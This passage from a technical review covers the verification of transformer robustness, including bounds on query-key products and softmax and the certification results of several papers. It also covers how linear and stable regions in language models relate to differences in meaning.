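|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At every corner of the box, at least one upper plane is exact, but at the centre both are too high by 1. This is the largest gap that remains when a verifier uses both planes, because the product of the two gaps is $(1-q^2)\,k(2-k)$, which is never above 1, so they can't both exceed 1.

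The largest gap is the width of $q$'s range times the width of $k$'s range, divided by four, so halving the range of $k$ halves the gap. For $k$ between 0 and 1, the upper planes are $q-k+1$ and $k$, and the largest gap is ½. Halving the range again reduces the gap to ¼, but repeated halving never reduces it to zero. Reducing it to 0.01 requires dividing $k$'s original range into 100 equal pieces, and each score in a head with 64-entry keys is a sum of 64 such products.

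A proof can still succeed, because the error only has to become smaller than the margin. If the smallest margin in the box is positive, fine enough splitting will prove it. The closer that margin is to zero, the more pieces the proof needs, and if it is exactly zero, no amount of splitting will give an answer.

Splitting a ReLU at zero follows a boundary between linear regions, but splitting $k$ at 1 does not match any boundary in the model, because the model computes the same function $qk$ on both sides.

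### One plane above and one below

In 2020, Shi and colleagues built the first verifier for transformers. It bounds every quantity in the model above and below by linear functions of the word vectors that are allowed to vary, and passes these functions from layer to layer. Because the functions have to stay linear, the verifier keeps only one plane above each product and one below. It always chooses these planes by the same rule, which in the example gives $2q-k+2$ above and $-k$ below. It bounds softmax in steps, using straight lines for the exponentials and the reciprocal and treating the division as another product. It also bounds each product of an attention weight and a value with its own planes.

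Using one plane gives a much looser bound than using two. At $q=1$ and $k=0$, the upper plane used is 4 too high, while the other upper plane is exact.

Keeping the link to the input still works far better than passing on plain intervals. On a three-layer model trained on Yelp reviews, the verifier could certify changes to one word's vector up to an average distance of 0.072. With intervals alone, that distance was about a hundred million times smaller.

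Shi and colleagues also searched the vocabulary for the closest word that changed the model's answer. The certified distance averaged 48% of the distance to that word in a one-layer model, 14% with two layers, and 7% with three. The formula for the gap suggests that this percentage falls with depth because loose bounds in one layer widen the ranges of both queries and keys in the next. If both ranges become 50% wider, the largest gap there grows by 125%. The researchers did not attempt BERT, a widely used language model at the time, because they considered it too challenging.

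### Blending the two planes

The plane that the 2020 verifier leaves out is just as good on average. In the example, both upper planes lie 1 above the product when averaged over the box, so the better choice depends on which part of the box matters for the rest of the network. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the planes with a method called BuFFeT. They write the smaller of the two upper planes with a ReLU:

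$$\min(2q-k+2,\;k)=(2q-k+2)-\max(0,\;2q-2k+2).$$

This expression isn't linear, but verifiers have well-tested ways to bound a ReLU. A ReLU is never below $\alpha$ times its input, for any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Replacing it with that line gives the plane

$$(1-\alpha)(2q-k+2)+\alpha k.$$

This is the plane from 2020 at $\alpha=0$ and the other original plane at $\alpha=1$. At $\alpha=½$ it is $q+1$, which is at most 2 above the product, whereas each original plane can be 4 above it.

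BuFFeT comes in two versions. The faster one sets every $\alpha$ to 0 or 1 with a rule from ReLU verification, which compares how far the ReLU's input can rise above zero with how far it can fall below. With the paper's formula, these distances are always equal, as in the example's range of −4 to 4, because both are the width of $q$'s range times the width of $k$'s. Any gains from this version must therefore come from the way the program breaks ties or from tighter ranges than the formula gives. The slower version adjusts every $\alpha$ by gradient descent until the margin's lower bound is positive.

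The researchers ran 1,400 verification tasks on ten sentiment classifiers, which had up to six layers or were based on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. Each task varied the vector of one word. For one-layer models, the new bounds were about as good as the old ones. For six-layer models, the faster version certified distances up to 1.8 times as large as the 2020 method, and the slower version up to 3.6 times. The slower version did worse in only one task but took 33 to 97 times as long as the 2020 method. On the six-layer models trained on film reviews, the average time rose from 11 seconds to 16 minutes.

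### Does splitting products help?

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends branch and bound to functions other than ReLU, including products. The program it presents, GenBaB, can split the range of either factor in a product. It looks up a good splitting point in a precomputed table, then estimates which split would improve the final bound most.

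The tests included small vision transformers with one or two layers and ReLU in their MLPs. The researchers removed images that a simple verifier could certify and images on which an attack had succeeded. Each pixel could change by 1/255.

| Model | Images left to certify | Without splitting | Splitting ReLUs only | Splitting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
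| 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from splitting ReLUs. Adding splits of products, exponentials, divisions and roots certifies only one or two more images per model.

This may be due to the small perturbations. Halving the ranges halves the error for an undecided ReLU but quarters the error for a product, because both of the product's factors have narrower ranges. For tiny changes to an input, the products are therefore close to linear and the ReLUs cause most of the error. The result is weak evidence about larger changes, for which the products matter more.

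### Solving the softmax step exactly

Once a verifier has a range for every score, it must bound the softmax average. The 2020 method bounds it with straight lines. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, replaced the lines with curved bounds that convex optimisation can still handle, and proved that these are tighter. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, removed the approximation at this step.

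Suppose each position $j$ has a coefficient $c_j$, a lower bound on how much its value would add to the margin if it received all the attention. The verifier needs the smallest possible attention-weighted average of these coefficients, given that each score lies in its own range. Raising one score always moves the average towards that position's coefficient, so the minimum occurs with every score at one end of its range. At the minimum, positions with coefficients below the average have their highest scores, and positions with coefficients above it have their lowest. The verifier can therefore sort the coefficients and check only the $K+1$ possible cut-offs between the two groups, where $K$ is the number of positions, instead of all $2^K$ combinations.

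For coefficients 0, 1 and 3, with each score between 0 and 1, the candidates are:

| Positions with the highest score | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| none | 1.33 |
| the one with coefficient 0 | 0.85 |
| those with coefficients 0 and 1 | 0.89 |
| all three | 1.33 |

The exact minimum is 0.85. For 16 positions, the method checks 17 candidates instead of 65,536.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested the method on small attention models that classify MNIST images of handwritten digits, using patches of the image as tokens. The baseline was CROWN, a standard verifier based on linear bounds. The percentages refer to images that the model classifies correctly:

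| Task | Tokens | Largest pixel change | CROWN | With Vertex-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1 | 49 | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| all ten digits | 16 | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| all ten digits | 16 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The large gains on two digits show that the softmax step was the main obstacle there. On ten digits, the correct answer must outscore nine others, and most images remain uncertified even with an exact softmax step. Some of those images may have a nearby input that changes the answer, so loose bounds may not be the only reason for the low rate.

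Vertex-Softmax is also fast. On one set of small attention blocks, it certified 50% of cases in about 0.04 seconds each, while a branch-and-bound verifier certified 29% in an average of more than six minutes. On a block with a residual connection, however, a verifier that adjusts its linear bounds by gradient descent certified 41% of cases at the smaller of two perturbations, compared with 34% for Vertex-Softmax.

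### What the score ranges leave out

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that no method can do better with the same information. Some combination of scores within the ranges produces the minimum, so any higher bound would be false for that combination. Improving the bound further requires information about how the scores vary together and with the values, which separate ranges don't capture.

If a query $q$ lies between 1 and 3 and two positions have keys 1 and 0.5, their scores are $q$ and $0.5q$, which range from 1 to 3 and from 0.5 to 1.5. A verifier that has only these ranges must allow for scores of 1 and 1.5, which would put the second position ahead. No query produces that pair, because both scores depend on the same $q$ and the first is always at least 0.5 higher. If the first position has the value 1 and the second has 0, the head's output is never below 0.62, but even an exact minimization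 over the ranges gives a lower bound of only 0.38.

Tokens are coupled through these correlations. Whether one position outscores another depends on the query and both keys together, through the quadratic inequality derived earlier. A separate range for each score can't express that condition.

The size of the loss varies. In a tiny test model with one row of attention, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi attribute 0.048 of the gap in the final bound to treating the scores as independent and 0.157 to bounding the values separately. With two rows, they attribute 0.228 to treating the scores as independent and another 0.151 to assuming the worst case for each row separately. This last loss also comes from ignoring coupling, because a single input may be unable to produce both worst cases.

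Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, keep the correlations by writing every score as a polynomial in the same perturbation variables. In the example, $q=2+\alpha$ with $\alpha$ between −1 and 1, so the scores are $2+\alpha$ and $1+0.5\alpha$. Their difference is $1+0.5\alpha$, which is never below 0.5.

The method also works when the keys vary. If the difference between the keys is $0.5+0.1\beta$, with $\beta$ between −1 and 1, the difference between the scores is

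$$(2+\alpha)(0.5+0.1\beta)=1+0.5\alpha+0.2\beta+0.1\alpha\beta.$$

Taking the worst value of each term separately gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.2. The true minimum is 0.4, so the bound is loose, but because it is positive, it proves that the first position always scores higher. The calculation can omit softmax because softmax keeps the order of the scores. In small test models where all tokens varied, this approach's certification rate for the top position averaged about 28 percentage points higher than CROWN's.

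Zhang and colleagues then applied the verifier to two first-layer heads of GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues had classified as duplicate-token heads, which attend from a repeated name to its previous occurrence. When every entry of every token's vector could change by up to 0.0005, the verifier proved that the position head 10 attends to most would stay the same in all 60 test prompts, but it could prove this for head 1 in only one. Part of this difference was already visible on the unchanged prompts, where head 10 attended most to the duplicate in all 60 cases and head 1 in only 36, although Zhang and colleagues present it as a difference that looking at single inputs would miss. The failed proofs also don't show that the position head 1 attends to most would change.

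### Exact answers for sparsemax

For their sparsemax transformers, Liao and colleagues used a quadratic-constraint solver instead of approximate bounds. On/off variables record the order of the scores, the positions with nonzero weight, and the state of each ReLU, while quadratic constraints express the products. The solver looks for the smallest change to the input that alters the model's answer. General solvers of this kind also enclose products between planes and split their ranges, so the result is exact only up to a small numerical tolerance.

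The model uses ten time steps of 14 measurements each to predict whether a car is about to leave its lane. It has one layer and about 1,600 neurons. Only the last time step may change, so there is very little coupling between tokens. Of the 100 scores in each head, 81 are constant, 18 multiply a varying vector by a fixed one, and only the last position's score with itself multiplies two varying vectors. The attention weights still multiply varying values.

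Even so, the problem had around 700 quadratic constraints and 2,500 on/off variables. Solving it took 39 minutes on average across five test inputs. Tighter ranges for the sparsemax weights and a search outwards from the original input together cut this to under four minutes. Some inputs in a later test still took more than an hour.

An exact solver can show that a network is not robust, where a verifier with loose bounds could only report that its proof failed. At a perturbation of 0.01, ordinary MLP networks of similar size were robust in all 100 test cases, and the transformers were robust in 69. For the other 31, the solver found an input that changes the transformer's answer.

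### How large a model can verifiers handle?

By 2026, verification had reached models the size of GPT-2, but only with weaker guarantees or narrower questions than for small models:

| Work | Largest model | What may vary | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, 2020 | 3 layers | one or two words | proof |
| Liao and colleagues | 1 layer, sparsemax | last of 10 tokens | exact answer |
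| GenBaB | 2-layer vision transformer | all pixels | proof |
| BuFFeT | 6 layers | one word | proof |
| Vertex-Softmax | 1 block | all pixels | proof |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-2 medium, 355 million parameters | all tokens | proof for the first layer, sampled error estimate beyond it |

For deeper layers, Zhang and colleagues replace the preceding layers with a linear approximation and add an allowance for its error, which they estimate from samples and multiply by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. A random and gradient-based search found no violations of this allowance in 450 tests. This is good evidence that the allowance is large enough, but an estimate from samples can't prove it. On GPT-2 medium, the method certified 41% of cases, taking about 45 minutes for each. A search for counterexamples found none in 91% of cases, so up to half of all cases may be stable but uncertified.

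Another way to reach this size is to change the model to remove its products. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) started from a GPT-2-sized model with sparsemax attention and a piecewise linear activation function, and removed its normalisation layers with almost no loss in performance. He then replaced attention heads with short programs that choose positions by each token's identity and place in the text. The attention weights are then constant for any given prompt, and no query multiplies a key.

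The result is a small circuit that determines whether a quotation should end with a single or a double quotation mark. Somani proved in 67 seconds that the circuit gives the right answer on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. He also proved that the answer stays the same when each entry of the final residual vector changes by up to 0.01. These proofs apply to the rebuilt circuit and don't show that the original model closes quotations the same way.

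### What a certificate says about regions

A verifier's intermediate results contain information about linear regions. If a ReLU neuron's pre-activation range excludes zero, the neuron has the same on/off state for every input in the box. In a hard-attention model without normalisation, the whole box lies in one linear region if this holds for every ReLU neuron and every head provably keeps the same top position. Someone interpreting the model could then use a single matrix for all inputs in it. In a softmax model, the same facts fix the spline code and each head's top position, but they do not guarantee that a single matrix works across the box.

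A neuron whose computed range includes zero may still never switch within the box, because the computed range may be wider than the true one. To show that a boundary passes through the box, a researcher needs two inputs in the box on which the neuron has different states, and can find them by running the model.

The final certificate gives even less information about regions, because a model's answer can stay the same across many boundaries. Somani saw this in a small model whose normalisation was replaced with a piecewise linear function. The proof method required the neighbourhood of each input to stay within one linear piece of that function. For 64 of 128 inputs, a change of 0.001 could reach another piece, so the method returned "unknown", although no tested change altered an answer. A certified box therefore lies inside a region where the answer is constant, and that region can contain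 a huge number of linear regions.

Certified boxes are also small compared with the differences between words. Changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, by Zhang and colleagues' calibration. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in the BuFFeT paper that a box around a word's vector may contain few meaningful alternatives, and suggest combining their verifier with methods that draw boxes around sets of related words. Those boxes would have to be much wider, and the planes that bound products are loosest on wide boxes.

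Certified distances can be useful without reference to regions. Shi and colleagues ranked the words in film reviews by how far each word's vector could move before the proof failed, with the smallest distance marking the most important word. They compared this ranking and a ranking by gradients with human sentiment ratings, in which a neutral word scores 0 and a very positive or negative one scores 2. The words ranked most important averaged 0.57 by certified distance and 0.47 by gradients, while those ranked least important averaged 0.01 and 0.40. The test used a one-layer model, where the bounds are tightest. In deeper models, a small certified distance could also mean that the bounds for that word are loose.

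## Do regions in trained language models match differences in meaning?

Regions in trained language models partly match differences in meaning. These models have stable regions, which are sets of activations over which the output barely changes, and a small step across the edge of one can change the predicted next token. Stable regions appear to be much larger than polytopes. The evidence that their edges follow meaning is weaker than the evidence that they exist, and the experiments on them changed activations at only one token position at a time.

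### Finding a stable region

In the newest experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, 2026) found stable regions, also called activation plateaus, in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Their experiments build on a simpler design by Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, 2024).

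Janiak and colleagues took two prompts that differ only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was" followed by "very" or "in". They ran Qwen2-0.5B on both and recorded the residual vectors $A$ and $B$ at the last position after the first layer. Then they ran the model on the first prompt again, but replaced $A$ with

$$A+\alpha(B-A)$$

for 50 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For each value they measured how far the final residual vector had moved from where it was at $\alpha=0$. Moving only the last position leaves the vectors, keys and values of all earlier tokens unchanged.

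If the model responded in proportion, this distance would rise in a straight line. For this pair and two others that the researchers considered dissimilar, the distance barely changed, jumped, and then barely changed again. The gap between the scores for the two most likely next words, "quiet" and "a", changed in much the same way. For three similar pairs, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the distance rose in an almost straight line.

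The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token excerpts from English books, on OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The median curve was steeper in larger models. It was nearly straight in OLMo models with random weights and steepened during training. The steepening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion one.

A steeper median could mean that more pairs lie in different regions or that the edges have become sharper. To examine this directly, Janiak and colleagues took two-dimensional slices of OLMo-7B's activation space and coloured each point by which of three reference outputs its output resembled. Before training, the colours blended smoothly. Later in training, patches of solid colour appeared with increasingly sharp borders, and some patches seemed to split.

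Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did find stable regions in Gemma-2-9B, but they rotated the vector instead of moving it along a straight line. It is unclear whether the method or the model version explains the difference.

The size of a stable region also depends on how much change counts as "barely". Nonaka (2026), in *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks*, a proposal for a student thesis, defines the region around an activation as the connected set of points whose outputs stay within a distance $r$ of that activation's output. A larger $r$ gives a larger region. By this definition any continuous network has stable regions, even one with random weights, so the interesting finding is the sharp edge. Compare a straight line from 0 to 1 with the steep curve

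$$f(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-20(x-0.5)}}.$$

Unlike polytopes, these regions depend on a choice of threshold, $r$. When we start at $x=0$, raising $r$ from 0.1 to 0.9 moves the edge of the region from 0.1 to 0.9 on the straight line, but only from 0.39 to 0.61 on the curve.

### One jump, many sign changes

Janiak and colleagues compared stable regions with polytopes using the gates in the last MLP layer of Qwen2-0.5B. Typically, hundreds or thousands of the layer's 4,864 gates had different signs at the two ends of the line, but the output usually jumped only once. They conclude that a stable region contains many polytopes, though they call their evidence on size indirect. The line probably crosses many more polytope boundaries than this count shows, because the count covers only one of the 24 layers and misses any gate that switches and then switches back.

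However, comparing the two ends doesn't show where along the line the gates switched. If they all switched during the jump, each flat stretch could lie inside a single polytope. Much of the switching probably does happen during the jump, because the vector that reaches the last layer moves a long way there and only a little on the flat stretches.

In later measurements on GPT-2 Large, researchers recorded the signs of the MLP neurons at every step along the line, counted the changes, and divided by the distance that the MLP's input had moved. This density rose moderately at the jump in most layers, but not for a pair of prompts whose curve was nearly straight. Polytope boundaries therefore seem to be denser at the edge of a stable region, but the moderate rise implies that they also occur elsewhere. The published results are for example pairs, so they don't show how general the pattern is.

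Nonaka notes that the edges in GPT-2 come mainly from the MLP layers, not attention. When researchers replaced the output of every attention layer with its average over all the steps, the curves hardly changed. Doing the same to the MLP layers removed the flat stretches and the jump. The curves also looked almost the same in the version of GPT-2 Large without normalisation.

Attention could have produced such curves, because softmax weights also follow an S-shape as one score overtakes another. In this test, the jump occurred without attention responding to the moving token. But the averaged attention outputs still carried information from the earlier tokens, which never changed, so the test does not show whether a different context would have moved the jump.

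### Do the edges follow meaning?

Janiak and colleagues suggest that stable regions correspond to differences in meaning. In addition to the six hand-picked pairs, they sampled others and sorted them by the maximum slope of their curves, on a scale where a straight line has slope 1. Pairs with a maximum slope below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, while those above 10 ended in different tokens.

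The identity of the last token is a simpler explanation than meaning. In one of the low-slope pairs, the fragments end "And when the" and "how much I am in the", and have little in common except "the". After only one layer, the vector at the last position probably still depends mostly on the token there, so the two vectors start out close together. A better test would compare synonyms with unrelated words whose vectors are equally far apart. In the larger Qwen2 models, the hand-picked similar and dissimilar pairs also differed less from each other, which Janiak and colleagues attribute to more capable models making finer predictions.

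Two texts on unrelated subjects can also have similar outputs if the same words are likely to follow them, because the final residual vector at the last position determines the prediction of the next token.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether meaningful directions reach the edge of a region sooner than mixtures of them. They compared six types of direction. For one type, they computed each direction by averaging the difference in activations over at least 30 pairs of sentences, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". This gave 33 directions, covering concepts such as gender, wealth and tense, as well as ten natural languages and nine programming languages. They rotated the activation vector at an early layer towards one direction, another, or a mixture of both, and recorded the angle at which the response near the end of the model passed a threshold.

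To describe the shape of the edge, they rescaled the two directions so that each one alone reaches it at distance 1. They then fitted the equation

$$x^p+y^p=1,$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the amounts of the two directions. If $p=2$, the edge is a circle and a mixture reaches it as soon as either direction alone. If $p$ is larger, the edge bulges outwards between the directions, and an even mixture has to go a distance of $2^{1/2-1/p}$. The results for Gemma-2-9B were:

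| Type of direction | Mean $p$ | Extra distance for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between matched sentences | 2.42 | 6% |
| Directions from a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 4% |
| Directions found by searching for a large effect | 2.21 | 3% |
| Differences between randomly paired texts | 2.05 | under 1% |
| Main directions of variation in the data | 2.03 | under 1% |
| Random directions | 2.03 | under 1% |

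The pattern held in all six models for the matched sentences, and it weakened steadily as the researchers turned those directions towards random ones. This is better evidence of a link with meaning than the 2024 comparison, because the randomly paired texts are a close control. The effect is small, though, and the edge is nearly as round between meaningful directions as between random ones.

The true effect could be larger if the researchers' directions only roughly match the ones the model uses. In a toy network with known features, $p$ was 3 to 3.4 along the true directions and 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. But a high $p$ alone doesn't identify a feature. When the researchers searched for directions with high $p$, they found some that did not otherwise behave like features, though they describe that work as preliminary.

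They interpret the results as a sign of error correction. A model that stores more features than it has dimensions must let some of them overlap, and it could suppress the resulting interference by responding less to mixtures than to single features. They say stable regions may also reflect general robustness learned in training, or a tendency to push unusual activations back towards typical ones.

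Two other papers seem to conflict with the idea of separate regions. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) moved Llama 3's input gradually between the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas" and found that its answers changed smoothly. A steep S-shaped curve is also smooth, so this does not rule out stable regions. Partway between the two words, the model gave the fruit's colour as green, so on that line it seems to pass through a third kind of answer instead of switching directly between red and yellow.

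*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) more directly challenges the idea that regions match meanings. It reports that language models do not cluster prompts with the same meaning and tend to move them farther apart. The paper bounds the difference between two prompts' outputs by multiplying the distance between their internal vectors by the slope of the output at one of them. This bound holds if the slope stays about the same between the two vectors. Two distant vectors in a stable region can still have nearly the same output, so distance alone does not rule out a match between regions and meanings. But the paper also finds that prompts with the same meaning get different next-token probabilities, which is evidence against a simple match.

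### What the 2022 experiments tested

Black and colleagues tested three predictions about polytopes. They expected neurons or directions with several unrelated meanings to pass through several groups of polytopes, each with a single meaning. To look for such groups, they clustered MLP activations from GPT-2 small with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points. Most clusters had one recognisable theme.

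The researchers then kept only the sign of each neuron's input and clustered the resulting spline codes by the number of digits in which they differed. This also produced meaningful clusters. Some contained references to figures and tables, while others contained decimal points or spans of time. One cluster from an early layer contained both "http" and "https".

They found it mildly surprising that the signs were enough, but codes from random hyperplanes would also group similar activations. A random hyperplane through the origin separates two vectors with a probability equal to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. Two vectors 18 degrees apart would therefore differ in about 10% of their digits, or 307 of the 3,072 in one layer of GPT-2 small. Clustering the codes shows that similar texts have similar activations, but not that training placed the boundaries between meanings. Repeating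 the analysis with random hyperplanes would test whether the trained boundaries match differences in meaning better than random ones do.

To compare polytopes with directions, Black and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation to find 64 directions in one layer. This method approximates activations as sums of a few directions with no negative weights. Most of the 64 directions had a single meaning. The researchers conclude that some directions keep their meaning across all the polytopes of a layer, which the polytope view does not imply.

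These codes came from MLP neurons at single token positions, and the clustering treated each token as a separate point. Attention had already mixed in information from other tokens, so the context affected the codes. But the experiment did not vary the context or record in the codes which positions the attention heads attended to, so it did not test how attention affects the boundaries.

The clearest test of the prediction about boundaries used InceptionV1, an image classifier without attention. For pairs of images, Black and colleagues counted the digits in which the spline codes differed and divided that count by the distance between the activations. In the trained network, this boundary density was lower for images of the same class than for images of different classes. The difference was small but far too consistent to be chance ($t=-14.7$), and it grew in later layers. In an untrained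 network, the density was not lower for images of the same class.

Dividing by distance matters because activations for images of different classes are also farther apart, so more boundaries would lie between them even if the boundaries were spread evenly. The result supports a link between boundaries and classes beyond the effect of distance, though most boundaries evidently have some other role.

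The third prediction was that a direction keeps its meaning until it crosses a dense band of boundaries. The researchers scaled hidden activations up and down and watched the predicted class. They found a dense band about halfway between the original activation and the origin. The band appeared even for directions made of random noise, but not in an untrained network. When they scaled activations up, the class often changed where boundaries were sparse. They concluded that the boundaries mark only the inner limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

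The network's matrix changes only at polytope boundaries, but a classifier's answer can change inside a polytope. Each class's score there is an affine function of the scale $s$, and the answer changes where the two highest scores cross. If those scores are $2+s$ and $1+2s$, the first is higher below $s=1$ and the second is higher above it, although every neuron stays in the same state.

### How boundary density changes during training

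Training can move region boundaries away from the data. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) measured the density of boundaries near an input by placing 50 points close to it, two along each of 25 perpendicular directions. They then counted the neurons in each layer whose sign varied across the 50 points.

The number of linear regions around the data usually rose while a network was learning to fit its training examples and fell much later. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, exact maps of two-dimensional slices showed that the region boundaries had gathered near the decision boundary, where the predicted digit changes, leaving larger regions around the training images.

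Humayun and colleagues also counted sign changes in the MLP layers of two transformers, a 12-layer GPT trained to predict the next character in Shakespeare and a model trained on modular addition. The count fell late in training in both. In the Shakespeare model, the fall began before accuracy on new text peaked and continued while the model became less prone to errors caused by small changes to the token embeddings.

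*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) notes that networks whose density of linear regions has dropped tend to be nearly piecewise constant. This looks like the sharpening of stable regions that Janiak and colleagues saw, with little change near the data and rapid change at the edges. The paper also relates the density to how much a network's output varies over the input space. Its theory covers ReLU networks, so applying it to transformers is only an analogy.

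Large language models may not follow the same course. The late fall came long after the smaller networks had fitted their training data, while language models usually see most of their text only a few times. The method can also miss curved boundaries, because a curved boundary can enter and leave the shape formed by the 50 points without separating any of them. A flat boundary that cuts through the shape always separates some of the points.

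Humayun and colleagues show that batch normalisation pulls boundaries towards the training data, and in their experiments it weakened or prevented the late fall. Black and colleagues used a version of InceptionV1 with batch normalisation, which may be one reason they found such a small difference between classes.

### Polytopes, groups or directions?

A single polytope is too fine a unit for describing meaning in these models. Replacing one word can switch hundreds of gates in one layer while the output changes only once, so a researcher could not name a separate meaning for most of the switches.

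Groups of polytopes could still match differences in meaning, and the crowding of boundaries at the edges of stable regions fits that idea. Shafran and colleagues found more evidence that groups of nearby activations share a meaning. They fitted Gaussian clusters to activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, then used a language model to judge whether each of 670 clusters shared a theme with its three nearest neighbours. At least one neighbour matched for 61% of the clusters, and all three matched for 20%. Clusters for happiness and surprise, for instance, belonged to a larger neighbourhood about emotions.

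An activation's position within its cluster also matters. Shafran and colleagues tried to locate the parts of Gemma's activations that determine its answers, using either the cluster centres alone or the centres plus the directions inside each cluster. The centres were enough for questions about a city's continent, country or language. But accuracy fell from 80% to 39% without the directions when the target was the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. A region can therefore specify a broad subject while a direction inside it carries a detail.

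Directions alone explain a good deal, as the 64 directions in GPT-2 and the results from 2026 show, but they do not predict the flat stretches and the jump. If the output depended on the activation only through fixed directions and a linear readout, moving the activation in a straight line would change the output at a constant rate. The evidence favours using directions as the main description of what an activation represents and regions to describe when a change takes effect, but it does not favour defining those regions by neuron signs.

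### How to measure the effect of context

None of the stable-region experiments changed an earlier token while moving the last token's activation, so they don't show how a region's edge shifts with the context. The coloured slices don't show this either, because each colour comes from comparing outputs computed in the context of its own reference prompt. If the earlier words of those prompts differ, the picture overlays three different functions.

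A simple first experiment would reuse the 1,000 pairs. Janiak and colleagues moved from $A$ to $B$ in the context of the first prompt. Moving along the same line in the context of the second prompt would show whether the jump happens at the same place. This test would detect a shift but would not distinguish additive coupling, in which the other tokens move a flat boundary without tilting it, from the multiplicative coupling that attention can add.

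Two lines from the same starting point can separate these cases. Suppose the edge near $A$ is the flat surface $w\cdot x=c$, and we move from $A$ in the directions $u$ and $v$. The distances to the edge are

$$s_u=\frac{c-w\cdot A}{w\cdot u}\qquad\text{and}\qquad s_v=\frac{c-w\cdot A}{w\cdot v}.$$

The ratio of the two distances does not depend on $c$, so if the context only shifts the edge, both distances grow or shrink by the same factor. With $w=(2,1)$ and directions along the two axes, the distances might be 0.5 and 1 in one context and 1 and 2 in another. If the context instead tilts the edge by changing $w$ to $(1,1)$, the distances become equal, so the tilt can be detected from the change in their ratio.

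A researcher would insert the same vectors at the last position in every context, because otherwise the first layer would already have mixed in some of the earlier words. The contexts should also have the same number of tokens, so that position embeddings stay the same.

Later MLP layers can bend the edge, so the ratio could change even without multiplicative coupling. A control would repeat each run with the attention patterns frozen at their values in the original context. The frozen model still mixes tokens and has its MLP layers, so any additional change in the full model must come from attention patterns that depend on the tokens.

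Gradually moving an earlier token's vector as well would map the edge in two dimensions. A 50-by-50 grid takes 2,500 runs per pair of prompts, so 1,000 pairs of ten-token prompts would need 25 million tokens, which is little for a model of this size. To test whether meaning affects the edge, some replacements for the earlier token could change the sense of the last word, as "river" and "savings" do before "bank", while others move the earlier vector equally far without changing that sense. If meaning determines where the edge lies, the first kind of replacement should move it more.
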